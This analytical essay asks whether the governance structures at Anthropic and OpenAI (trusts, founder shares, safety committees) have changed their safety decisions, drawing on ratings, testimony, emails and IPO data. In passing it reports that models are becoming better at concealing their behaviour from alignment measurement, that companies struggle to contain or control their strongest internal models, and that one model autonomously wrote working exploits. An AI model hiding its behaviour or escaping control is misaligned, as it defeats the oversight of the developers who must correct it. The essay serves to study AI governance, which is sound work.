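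Anthropic's spending commitments may create more commercial pressure than any shareholder could. The company raised about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. At the end of September, it had committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. It will have to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments. The trust could replace four directors, but their successors would inherit the same contracts. A board that wanted to delay a lucrative model for six months would have to consider how to pay for the data centers in the meantime.

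### When the founders leave

The founders keep control only while at least three of the seven remain in their group. As founders leave, those who stay hold more power, and when three are left, any two can decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote.

After the share disappears, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Reuters compared this with the US Senate, where only some seats come up at each election. Many companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, and it would stop public shareholders from replacing all their directors at once.

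Class A could also grow a great deal if Amazon and Google sell their 28% of Anthropic, because the shares would generally gain votes when sold to unaffiliated buyers.

The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The choice of trustees therefore matters more over time. If overruling the trust requires the founders' votes, their departure could also remove that check and leave the trustees answerable mainly to one another.

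Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who isn't bound by its mission acquires the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak by itself, since hardly anyone can enforce a PBC's purpose.

### Does this protect the mission or the founders?

Reuters quoted Anthropic's justification that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and his co-authors argued that the trust would commit the company to safety while still letting investors make a profit. Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard, also helped design the trust. In their view, a company that might have to give up large profits for safety needs protection from people who would rather have the money. The founders' share provides that protection now, and the trust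 will provide it later.

Anthropic has strong protection from takeovers. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its board could refuse even a very high offer, and a bidder who bought every Class A share would still not control the board.

But the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis is less convinced that Anthropic has done enough to make itself accountable, and argued that its mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and studies unequal voting rights, discussed a related problem with Kevin Frazier in a podcast interview about what would make safety commitments last when they are in "stark tension with profit" (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

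The founders' share doesn't solve that problem, because it keeps the founders in charge whether they choose safety or profit. They have plenty of reason to care about the share price, since together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Their pledge to give most of that stake away reduces this conflict of interest, but even a founder who plans to donate the money might want the stake to be worth more.

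The trust is harder to explain as a way of protecting the founders. If they had only wanted to stay in control, they could have kept their 50.1% and elected the whole board. Instead, they gave up four of its seven seats to a body that can dismiss any of them from management. The trustees can also influence decisions without dismissing anyone, as they reportedly did with one model release.

The structure protects the mission best when the founders and trustees are united against a bidder or impatient shareholders. If they disagree with each other, the trustees have more power on the board, but the founders may be able to take that power away with the employees' help. The trustees could improve their chances by keeping all four of their board seats filled and recruiting someone who can assess the company's safety research. They could also ask Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, so that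 employees would know what they were voting to change.

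## Did the terms change decisions about safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a small group the job of protecting the company's mission. OpenAI's group is its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Anthropic's is the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These groups make a lab safer only if they change what it does. The best evidence of that would be a case where one of them changed a decision about training a model, releasing it or paying for safety work, against the wishes of managers or investors.

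A guardian who encourages managers to do what they already intended has not changed their decision, so each case needs evidence that the guardian took part and that managers or investors wanted a different outcome. In the table, a point is *documented* if sworn testimony or a company's own records support it, *reported* if it rests on press accounts, and *claimed* if someone has merely asserted it or a rule implies it.

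| Decision | The guardians' part | Did managers or investors want something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the release of its Mythos model, April 2026 | Reported: the trustees encouraged it | No evidence |
| OpenAI's SSC asks for two delays | Documented: the committee's chair testified to the requests | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, 2026 | Claimed: a company rule required it to consult the trustees | No sign that the trustees resisted |
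| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | None known | No, the chief executive led the refusal |

The short list is unsurprising, because Anthropic designed the trust for "key junctures" whose consequences would reach far beyond the company. It is more worrying that no case clearly passes both tests.

### Mythos and the trustees' encouragement

Anthropic had obvious reasons to be careful with Mythos. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, the model found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human help, sometimes for less than $50.

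The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to release Mythos only to a limited group. This fits Kahn's description of their role, which includes advising the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. But the managers may have already favored a limited release, since a wave of attacks using Mythos would have badly hurt Anthropic's business as well as the public.

The trustees also couldn't have forced the decision, because the trust's directors became a majority of the board only shortly after Anthropic published its assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 7 April. The trustees' advice could still have mattered if the managers were undecided, but that is much less than stopping a dangerous release.

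The US government did overrule Anthropic two months later. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, and the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days. The public could see what Anthropic had wanted to do, who stopped it and on what authority, but nothing comparable is public about the trust.

### The delays at OpenAI

The strongest evidence that a guardian intervened is testimony from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, that the committee formally requested delays twice. People seldom formally request something that is already happening, so the committee probably changed OpenAI's plans.

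How much this mattered for safety depends on how long a committee held back a model and why. A three-day delay so that staff can finish a test is useful but small, while a three-month delay because the safeguards don't work is what safety-motivated funders hoped for. It also depends on how managers reacted, since some may have been glad of the extra time.

The SSC is also more important because OpenAI's leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group below it, a power the Future of Life Institute recommended removing. An SSC that reports to the nonprofit is harder for managers to ignore.

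Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily keep it out of use. OpenAI told the institute that staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. If the main danger is a model that can act on its own inside the company, the committee would have to step in before internal use begins.

### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more dangerous. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said any change would need the board's approval after consultation with the trust, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under that rule, the trustees could object to a change but not veto it.

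In 2026 Anthropic made a very large policy change that required this process. The old policy committed it to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new one, the company will only consider pausing, and the decision will depend partly on what its competitors are doing. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

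If Anthropic followed its own rule, the trustees knew about the change before the board approved it. They may have agreed with it or objected and lost. Agreeing could have been reasonable, because if a careful lab stops alone, less careful labs may get ahead. But neither possibility is evidence that the trust protects safety commitments when management wants to weaken them.

The trustees have a firmer role under the current policy. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks that other companies' systems already pose, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

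This is a real veto, and the trustees hold it themselves rather than through the directors they choose. It also covers the excuse a lab in a race will find most tempting. If the trustees asked for this power in return for accepting the end of the old commitment, it may be their biggest achievement so far, but it could equally have been management's idea.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. Two of the four companies have guardians with special powers and the other two are ordinary businesses, so competition seems to have affected these commitments much more than company structure did.

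Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support slowing down or pausing only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, do the same. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's listing documents as confirming that it won't slow down alone, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, objecting to their use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that a public benefit company is really tested when the benefit is costly. By that standard, the refusal is one of the best examples in Anthropic's record of the company acting for public benefit.

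It is much less clear that the company's structure played any part in the refusal. Dario Amodei led it, and there is no sign that the trust's directors, who were not yet a majority of the board, had to push him. Amodei also did not need the legal protection of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because courts rarely second-guess an ordinary board that turns down a customer.

A comparison with OpenAI also suggests that the founders mattered more than the terms. A nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, but the company, like several others, dropped earlier bans on military work and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic did the same before its dispute with the Pentagon. So a strong structure on paper has not reliably predicted how a lab treats military customers.

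Anthropic's terms could have helped in one way, by making it hard for anyone with mainly financial interests to replace Amodei for losing the business. Amazon and Google could not vote, and commercial investors as a whole elected few directors. If this protection mattered, the non-voting shares did more than the trust to provide it. But it would have mattered only if investors had wanted to punish him, and no public evidence suggests they did.

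The refusal also left some military uses open. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike that killed around 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei conceded he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He said the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a person made the final decision.

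### How the labs score

Individual decisions are hard to judge from outside. Comparing the labs' overall safety records is easier but less direct. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety ratings, published in July 2026 and using evidence up to 3 June, cover nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers.

Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the results across the six areas.

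| Company | Special terms | Overall score | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 (C+) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | PBC with nonprofit control | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | None | 2.01 (C) | C- | D |
| Meta | None | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| xAI | None since 2024 | 0.65 (F) | F | F |

Existential safety here means a lab's preparations to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) scored below 0.9 overall.

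The two labs with special terms have the highest scores, averaging 2.47, while the seven without them average 0.93. Much of this gap comes from including Chinese and European companies that publish little about safety. The three American companies without special terms average 1.33.

Google DeepMind's score is hard to explain by the terms. The lab failed to win independence from Google and has no trust or charity above it, but it finished only 0.27 points behind OpenAI. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has special terms, yet their scores differ by 1.36 points, about twice the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Something other than these terms is therefore producing large differences between labs.

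The ratings also give companies some credit for the terms themselves. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Google's whistleblowing policy scored 5.6 out of 10 and Anthropic's scored 5.7, so Anthropic's much better governance grade must reflect something else, such as its structure or how it has treated staff who complain.

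The companies rank in the same order without the governance grade. On the other five letter grades, Anthropic averages about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.6 points on all six letter grades to a little under 0.5 on these five.

The reviewers' reliance on what companies disclose is a bigger problem. The institute acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a company has poor safety practices or is just secretive about them, and that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the ratings began, which may have lowered its score. A lab that has built its reputation on safety has more reason to publish information about its practices, so it will probably look somewhat safer than it is.

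The institute also has an indirect connection to one of the companies, because institute co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and kept their individual grades confidential, but its staff selected the indicators and gathered the evidence.

### Safer founders or safer structures?

Even perfectly accurate ratings could not show that the terms work. Founders who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust, and they are also more likely to pay for safety research with or without one. Labs with these terms could therefore score better even if the terms had no effect.

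Suppose there are ten labs, five with careful founders and five with careless ones. The careful founders' labs all score 2.5, the careless founders' labs all score 1.0, and having a trust doesn't affect a lab's score. Four of the careful founders set up trusts, and so does one careless founder who wants good publicity.

The five labs with trusts then average 2.2, and the five without average 1.3. The trusts in this example have no effect on safety, but an outsider who didn't know which founders were careful might conclude from the gap of nearly a whole grade that trusts make labs safer.

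Comparing labs whose founders are equally concerned about safety would solve this problem in principle, but there are only a few leading labs, and nobody has a good way to measure a founder's concern. Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals, yet xAI received a failing grade. Google DeepMind's score fits the view that founders matter more than structure, since Demis Hassabis has long been concerned about safety, but Google's size and its fear of bad publicity might also explain the score.

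A lab whose structure changes while the same people stay in charge would be more informative. xAI dropped its benefit status in May 2024, and Musk controlled it before and after. The institute published its first ratings that November, so there is no score from before the change to compare. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but that was much too long after the change of legal form to attribute the fall to it.

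OpenAI's grade slipped from a C+ to a C after it restructured in October 2025. The grade could have fallen even if OpenAI's practices had stayed the same, because the institute added two indicators in the latest edition, on major safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

The effect of Anthropic's structure may be easier to judge once its founders leave. The trust will still choose most of the board, so if the company remains as careful under managers who didn't found it, the structure will deserve more of the credit. But finding out could take decades, which is too long for a funder deciding what to ask of a lab today.

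### Safeguards that work without a veto

Defenders of the terms can reasonably argue that, even without visible vetoes, a safeguard may deter managers from proposing reckless plans.

A small model shows when this would happen. Suppose managers think of ten risky releases over several years. Each is worth $100 million to them if the guardian allows it, but costs them $50 million in wasted work and embarrassment if the guardian blocks it. Proposing a release is worthwhile only if the chance of a block is less than two in three.

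| Chance that the guardian blocks a risky release | Releases proposed | Vetoes | Risky releases that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a useless guardian and an excellent one both veto nothing, but more risky releases go ahead under the useless one. The number of risky releases that go ahead is therefore the better measure. Counting vetoes can mislead, because the guardian with the most vetoes still lets four risky releases through.

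But deterrence works only if managers believe the guardian will act. At OpenAI, three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days. Managers know that the new directors may well have learned to avoid a fight.

For more than a year, Anthropic's trust did not fill the board seats it needed for a majority. According to the Associated Press, the trust also cannot appoint or remove the director in its fourth seat without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board if they disagree with it. Managers who understood these limits had little reason to fear dismissal.

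The trustees also have a simpler threat that doesn't depend on the charter. If one of them resigned and said publicly that Anthropic was being reckless, it could badly damage the company. That risk might deter managers from the worst decisions even if the trust had no directors on the board.

This threat is less credible if trustees can later take senior jobs at Anthropic, because some may become reluctant to embarrass the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a rule making trustees wait a few years before taking such jobs would help.

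Deterrence did not preserve either company's commitment to pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, said in a statement on the institute's website that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". If he is even partly right, the guardians have not deterred managers from making such plans.

### Models that staff don't trust

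A much harder test of the terms may already have begun. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than the ones they sell and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop.

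OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If either company now wants to release one of these models and a guardian refuses, the terms will have worked as their supporters hoped. If the companies hold the models back themselves, outsiders will again struggle to tell whether the guardians had any influence.

Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A model that helps build its successor could be dangerous even if no customer uses it. Guardians who wait to be asked about a public launch could therefore miss the most important decision.

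At Anthropic, the board's safety and risk committee would do much of the early work. According to KSL, its members in late October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, two of the directors the trust had chosen. Narasimhan has useful experience from running a drug company, where a bad trial result can end years of expensive work. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they would depend heavily on the staff who are now raising doubts.

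Commercial pressure makes it harder to refuse. Sarah Kreps wondered whether American labs would reconsider some of their safeguards as Chinese competitors offered models that answer almost anything. Sharma suggested that before approving any launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, so that they know whether they can afford to say no.

Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model for 90 days. Its commitments due within a year came to $70.7 billion at the end of September, or about $17 billion for every 90 days. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which brought in much more. It could therefore pay those bills for 90 days even with no revenue, and delaying one model would cost far less than that. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because most of its spending commitments fall due after the first year.

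### What the companies could disclose

The trust's rules are now easier to study because Anthropic included the trust agreement in its October listing documents. The main thing outsiders lack is a record of how the trustees have used their powers.

OpenAI could start by explaining the two delays Kolter described. It would only need to name the models and say how long each delay lasted, what changed in the meantime, and whether managers had wanted to go ahead. Anthropic could publish the advice its trustees gave on Mythos and on the revised scaling policy. It could also announce each time the trustees approve or reject a risk report that relies on the danger from other companies' models.

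Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, already ends with a two-page commentary from the trust. The trustees could use those pages to list the decisions they reviewed and the changes they asked for.

To find out whether the guardians deter managers, outsiders would need to know what managers planned before consulting anyone. For every major model, each company could keep a dated log of its original plan, the guardians' response and the final decision. It could publish the entries a year later, when most commercial secrets would be stale. Sharma also proposed that whoever overrides a safety pause should have to record the reasons before the release, which would stop managers from inventing a justification afterwards.

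Gadinis expects public shareholders to get more information from Anthropic just by asking questions. But they can't easily sue to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma noted that to do so, outside investors need at least 10% of the relevant votes, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit.

The companies should also publish the cases in which their guardians asked for nothing. If they chose which entries to release, they could publicize two delays and leave out 20 models that the guardians approved without asking a question.

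## Did the terms attract staff and investors?

A trust or committee that never blocks a release can still benefit a lab by helping it hire people and raise money. The best evidence about hiring is the correspondence between OpenAI's founders in the lab's first years. The evidence about investors now includes a share price, but it is much less informative than it looks.

### What the founders wrote about recruitment

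In November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. He also planned to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Brockman thought the launch announcement mainly had to appeal to the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire. Musk wanted to win over the public too, but by December he was telling Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers and hoped the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure.

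The founders also used openness to recruit. In January 2016 a critic warned Musk that publishing AI research could help reckless people build something dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favored sharing everything for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed. When a fact checker from Wired asked about openness two months later, Brockman wrote in a draft answer that OpenAI gave away its research because this would most benefit the world. He warned that the policy might change but didn't mention recruitment.

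TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes a little too far, because Sutskever also wrote in his email that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists. But the founders did give a different reason for openness in private than in public.

Brockman was just as frank about nonprofit status. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit and work harder on safety. In the same passage he wrote that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. The emails show that the founders didn't need a funder to persuade them that a safety mission would help the lab. They don't show that the founders were insincere, since Brockman seems to have believed in the mission as well as found it useful.

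### How much pay did the mission save?

From the start, OpenAI relied on pay as well as its mission to attract staff. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits huge counteroffers. He thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. The next day OpenAI raised every founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked the team to promise to ignore other offers.

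In February 2016, Brockman listed what some researchers could earn elsewhere. The stock in the table is in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran at the time.

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's offer |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind | $275,000 plus stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $275,000 plus stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $300,000 including a bonus |
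| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, offered verbally | $275,000 plus stock |

At Brockman's conversion rate, the founding team's stock was worth roughly $260,000, bringing total compensation to about $535,000. Goodfellow would then have taken a pay cut of about 30% and Zaremba about 57%, while Schulman would have earned more than DeepMind had offered. Tulloch, who faced a cut of more than 60%, was close to accepting but worried about the money.

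The mission was worth at most these gaps to each person, and probably less. A researcher might also accept lower pay to work with brilliant colleagues, or because the lab has promised to look after its early staff if it succeeds, as OpenAI had.

Musk responded to the list by offering more. Two years later Brockman reported, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." OpenAI could apparently match its rivals on everything except pay, and some candidates chose the higher pay. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it said one reason was to attract employees with startup-like equity.

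### Following people rather than structures

Some of OpenAI's former staff have said that its structure attracted them. In April 2025 twelve of them, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. In it they said that OpenAI regularly cited the nonprofit's control when recruiting, according to Firstpost. They also described a staff meeting around the end of 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety ahead of short-term gains. Dario Amodei and others were leaving at about that time, so Altman had good reason to reassure those who stayed. The judge declined to accept the brief because it made factual claims and didn't help with the legal questions.

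One of the twelve, Todor Markov, was harsher in a separate declaration, calling OpenAI's Charter a "smoke screen" that served to "attract and retain idealistic talent" without restraining the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

Markov had moved to Anthropic, as several of Amodei's colleagues had before him. According to Contrary Research, 14 researchers eventually followed Amodei out of OpenAI. They left a company with a profit cap and a nonprofit in charge for one that had neither, which suggests they weren't mainly choosing the lab with the strictest terms on paper. One of Anthropic's founders explained that the group trusted one another and wanted to work together, and Markov's declaration was largely about whether Altman was honest. The structure seems to have mattered less to these people than who was running the company.

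Anthropic has since had little difficulty hiring. Amodei said in November 2024 that it had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, and had then deliberately slowed hiring to keep standards high. The Long-Term Benefit Trust existed before this growth began, so the trust alone explains the timing poorly. Anthropic's models, revenue and share price were all improving quickly, and each makes a job there more attractive.

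The mix of people has probably changed too. Shortly after the listing, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described tension between true believers, effective altruists and staff hoping to profit from the IPO, as well as an acrimonious split with the safety movement. As the shares become more valuable, someone's decision to join or stay becomes weaker evidence that they care about the mission.

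### Why mission-driven staff turned on the board

OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 is the hardest test so far of how far employees who join a lab for its mission will go to support it. OpenAI had recruited staff by promising that a nonprofit was in charge. In the letter, about nine in ten employees threatened to leave unless the nonprofit's directors resigned.

Money is the most obvious explanation, since the dismissal threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. In September 2017, while negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, OpenAI co-founders Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. They wrote that they hadn't pressed the question of who would control AGI because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" Since equity distracted even two founders who cared so much about control, it could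 easily have had the same effect on 700 employees.

But staff could also have signed out of concern for the mission. In the letter, they accused the directors of undermining it, and the directors had offered no safety reason for the dismissal. Someone who thought OpenAI was the lab most likely to build AGI safely had good reason to stop it from collapsing.

Toner has suggested that staff signed partly under pressure. She said they believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation. Once most of their colleagues had signed, refusing would have achieved little and might have been awkward if Altman came back.

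The financial explanation would be easier to judge if OpenAI disclosed whether employees with little stock signed the letter less often. Markov's case suggests that equity doesn't decide everything, since a large part of his savings was in OpenAI stock and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. However, he had already left the company, and twelve former employees are very few compared with the 700 who signed the letter. People who joined specifically to work on safety may well behave differently from everyone else. If so, a lab can't count on its whole staff to defend a safety term just because the term helped to recruit them.

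OpenAI's staff had more influence on safety when the lab was small. In January 2018 the founders were considering raising money through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency. Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns, and planned to consult everyone first because it was "really important we get buy-in". The founders dropped the idea within weeks, but Musk had also refused to support it, so the decision can't be credited to staff alone. OpenAI was still a nonprofit and had no shares to give them.

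### What investors paid

Investors had more practical reasons for accepting OpenAI's unusual structure. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies might invest with their returns capped at 50 times their investment. She wrote that they seemed "willing just for access reasons", meaning access to the technology. A year later Altman reported that possible investors in the next round seemed to like the capped structure. This evidence is consistent with investors tolerating the cap to get something else they wanted.

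Anthropic's listing is a much larger test. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), but strong demand let it charge $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering initially raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. After the underwriters bought their extra shares, the total rose to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest.

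Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Harmantas, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% in Nasdaq debut after record IPO*). They closed that day at just over $97, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day they fell almost to the offer price before closing at $88.91.

The terms didn't deter investors, but we can't tell whether investors liked them, because nobody knows how much they would have valued the same company without them. The table uses invented percentages to show how four very different opinions of the terms could all lead investors to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

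| What investors think of the terms | What they would pay for the same company without them |
|---|---|
| They ignore them | $1.5 trillion |
| They think the terms reduce its value by 10% | $1.67 trillion |
| They think the terms raise its value by 10% | $1.36 trillion |
| They think founder control adds 10% and the trust takes away 10% | $1.52 trillion |

The fourth opinion is quite plausible. An investor might think the founders are the best people to run the company and see the trust as a nuisance that will probably never matter.

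Early trading shows how easily other news and market mood can hide investors' opinions about governance. The shares fell about 20% between the first trade and the second day's close, although control of the company had not changed. A 5% discount for the trust would be worth $75 billion, but it would be invisible among movements of that size.

The buyers in the $26 billion private sale paid $83 for each non-voting share, the same price the public paid for shares with votes. The equal price is weak evidence of how much investors value votes, because outsiders can't outvote the founders anyway and the non-voting shares generally gain votes on resale. The buyers also had other reasons to invest, since most of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Zinner reported that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion came from Google and the chipmaker AMD under financing they had already agreed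 to provide.

### What the critics expected

Some analysts thought Anthropic's governance could hurt the share price more than help it. Before Anthropic published its plans, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave the governance a score of 8.0 but said it could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5. That was the widest range on PitchBook's scorecard. PitchBook didn't yet know whether the founders would keep control or whether the trust would keep its status.

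The governance experts ABC News consulted worried more about accountability than about price. They pointed out that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. That freedom also makes it hard for investors to price the benefit, because they can't easily tell how much profit the company will give up for it. The large investors who campaign against unequal voting rights object to founder control in general, and their objections evidently didn't keep the price within its planned range.

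Investors did accept one obviously costly promise, Anthropic's pledge of at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, to a public benefit fund. The fund doesn't constrain how the company builds AI, but investors' acceptance of the pledge suggests that they will tolerate a visible cost of several percent if they want a stock badly enough. If so, they might also tolerate a safety term that costs them about as much.

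Anthropic's prospectus devoted about 69,800 words to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because the models are getting better at concealing their behavior, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

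Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's disclosure is prudent but isn't evidence that it will act on these risks. Mowshowitz thought the filing downplayed both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company presumably expected investors to dislike that willingness. OpenAI's 2015 announcement, by contrast, presented its nonprofit structure as a reason for researchers to join. Both companies seem to have judged that a commitment to safety that requires sacrifices appeals more to researchers than to shareholders.

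OpenAI's investors attached conditions to their money and had to say which terms they wanted to change. Those conditions are better evidence that investors put a negative value on particular terms than any share price is.

### Do customers care?

Business customers could in principle make a safety reputation profitable even if shareholders don't value it, but there is little evidence that they do, and some evidence suggests the opposite. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

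Customers also appear to react quickly to model quality. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow for the company. He attributed this largely to a period when its models had fallen behind in practical use, though complaints about data retention and the time of year may have contributed. The trust was in place throughout, and it didn't keep customers who preferred a rival's model.

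A company that says it chose a lab for safety may also mean something much narrower than preventing catastrophe. A bank, for example, wants a model that keeps its data private and doesn't invent figures. A lab can sell those qualities without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

### When attraction works against safety

A term that attracts careful researchers makes a lab safer as long as they stay careful, which is harder once they own valuable shares. The way a lab pays its staff therefore has a large effect on how much attracting them conflicts with safety.

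Altman seems to have anticipated this problem in 2015, when he suggested giving OpenAI's researchers stock in Y Combinator's startups so that their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". They could then get rich even if OpenAI released nothing. Musk objected that paying a nonprofit's staff in another organisation's stock made their incentives less clear. The 2019 restructuring gave employees a stake in OpenAI itself. By November 2023, the people with the most power over whether the board survived owned shares in the company it was supposed to restrain.

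A lab that wanted its staff to defend a safety term could revive a version of Altman's idea by replacing part of their equity with shares in a broad fund of other companies. It would probably have to pay more overall, since some recruits join because they expect the lab's stock to rise sharply, though losing those recruits might not be bad for safety.

### Testing what draws people in

When a lab drops a term, it has a chance to find out whether anyone had joined because of it. OpenAI dropped its profit cap and narrowed the nonprofit's role in October 2025. It could compare how many job offers were accepted in the year before and the year after, counting safety researchers separately from other engineers. The figures below are invented.

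| Offers accepted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Other engineers | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

Both groups would have seen the same company with the same models and roughly the same share price, so the extra 15 points among safety researchers could reflect the change in structure. It could also mean that rivals had started to bid more for safety researchers. Comparing the two groups at Google DeepMind, whose structure didn't change at that time, would help rule that out. The analysis would also have to account for pay, because OpenAI might have kept its acceptance rate up by offering more.

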